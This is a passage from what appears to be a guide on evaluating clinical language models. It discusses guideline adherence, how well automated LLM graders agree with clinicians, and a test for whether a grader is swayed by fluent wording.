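The edition of the article also matters. For recommendations that had recently changed, supplying the updated article raised adherence by an average of 15 points, while supplying the outdated one lowered it below the level with no article. A team should therefore test the models with the same documents and retrieval method that the hospital will use.

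Graders can score separately whether the rationale states the right rule and whether the recommendation follows that rule for the patient. The team can also lower the blood pressure threshold from 110 to 100 in a test copy of the triage guideline and tell the model to use that copy. If the model quotes the new threshold but still treats a pressure of 105 as too low, it has cited the rule without applying it.

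A language model that isn't given the guideline's text may get even the citation wrong. In Tan and colleagues' study, the models gave the correct guideline title for only 3.6% to 29.7% of the recommendations.

### How well automated graders match clinicians

In Zhou and colleagues' study, experts needed about 62 hours on average to grade a model's rationales by hand, while a language model took about five. Many teams therefore use a language model as the grader to save time, but its accuracy depends heavily on the information it is given.

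When Zhou and colleagues gave the grader the experts' list of points, its scores had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.87 with the experts' scores. Without the list, the grader could hardly distinguish good rationales from ones that merely sounded good. The correlation was only 0.01 to 0.27, and the grader scored all twelve models between 0.82 and 0.91, although the experts' scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

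Buckley and colleagues compared graders with physicians on five tasks, using 9,217 physician scores. The table shows how often the best of three leading models came close to the physicians' score, and how often physicians came close to each other's scores.

| Task | Best automated grader | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation notes | 82% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 77% |
| Emergency diagnoses | 91% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 88% |
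| Structured diagnostic reasoning | 68% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 67% |
| Difficult published diagnoses | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Patient management | 84% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 95% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the graders would do in practice, because a hospital would have to choose one before knowing which was best. On structured diagnostic reasoning, GPT-5 matched the physicians only 30% of the time and Claude 28%. Claude was the strictest of the three on the published diagnoses and the most lenient on the emergency ones, so a single correction for strictness would not work.

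Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller grading model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task, which raised its agreement by 4 to 15 percentage points. Putting scored examples in the prompt was less reliable and sometimes lowered agreement. The trained model reproduces any bias of the physicians who scored the examples.

High agreement with clinicians can overstate how well a grader works. Bergamaschi and colleagues' grader gave exactly the same score as physicians for 89% of 200 plans, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions using those same plans. If physicians gave about 80% of the plans the top score, a grader that gave every plan the top score would match them about 80% of the time. Tan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.70 for applying guidelines, but that figure excludes the roughly 44% of replies that clinicians considered a partial match. The grader had to pass or fail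 each of these replies, and it passed 43% of them.

A hospital should compare the automated grader with its own clinicians on new cases, separately for each criterion. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends this partly because, in an earlier comparison, even the best of five automated graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria. Two clinicians should also grade some of the same cases, because clinicians don't always agree. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), physicians comparing the same two answers agreed about 74% to 77% of the time.

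#### Fluent wording

*From Small to Large* (2026) shows two explanations of the same exam question that are similar in length and equally confident but differ on one anatomical fact, which makes one answer right and the other wrong. A grader that relies on style would give both the same mark. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that automated graders relied more than experts did on how closely the wording matched the reference answer, and often missed errors of context. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cites evidence that clinical graders may favour AI-written answers over human ones, partly because of their length and style.

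A grader that passes flawed rationales can rank the wrong model first. Suppose 70% of model A's rationales and 65% of model B's are sound, and the grader passes 95% of sound rationales from either model. If it also passes 30% of flawed ones from either model, model A scores 75.5% and model B 72.3%, which is the right order but a smaller gap. If the grader instead passes 50% of model B's flawed rationales because model B writes more fluently, model B scores 79.3% and ranks first.

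A language model used as a grader might also score its own writing too highly. Buckley and colleagues found no consistent sign of this in the three models they tested, but using a grader from a company with no model among the candidates avoids the risk.

Before grading any candidates, the team can test whether wording affects the grader's scores. It takes about 50 rationales that clinicians have already graded and makes two altered copies of each. One copy is longer and more polished but has the same content, so its score should stay the same. The other keeps the style but includes an error in one decisive fact, so it should lose credit for that fact. If the grader often fails either test, clinicians should grade the shortlisted models' rationales themselves.
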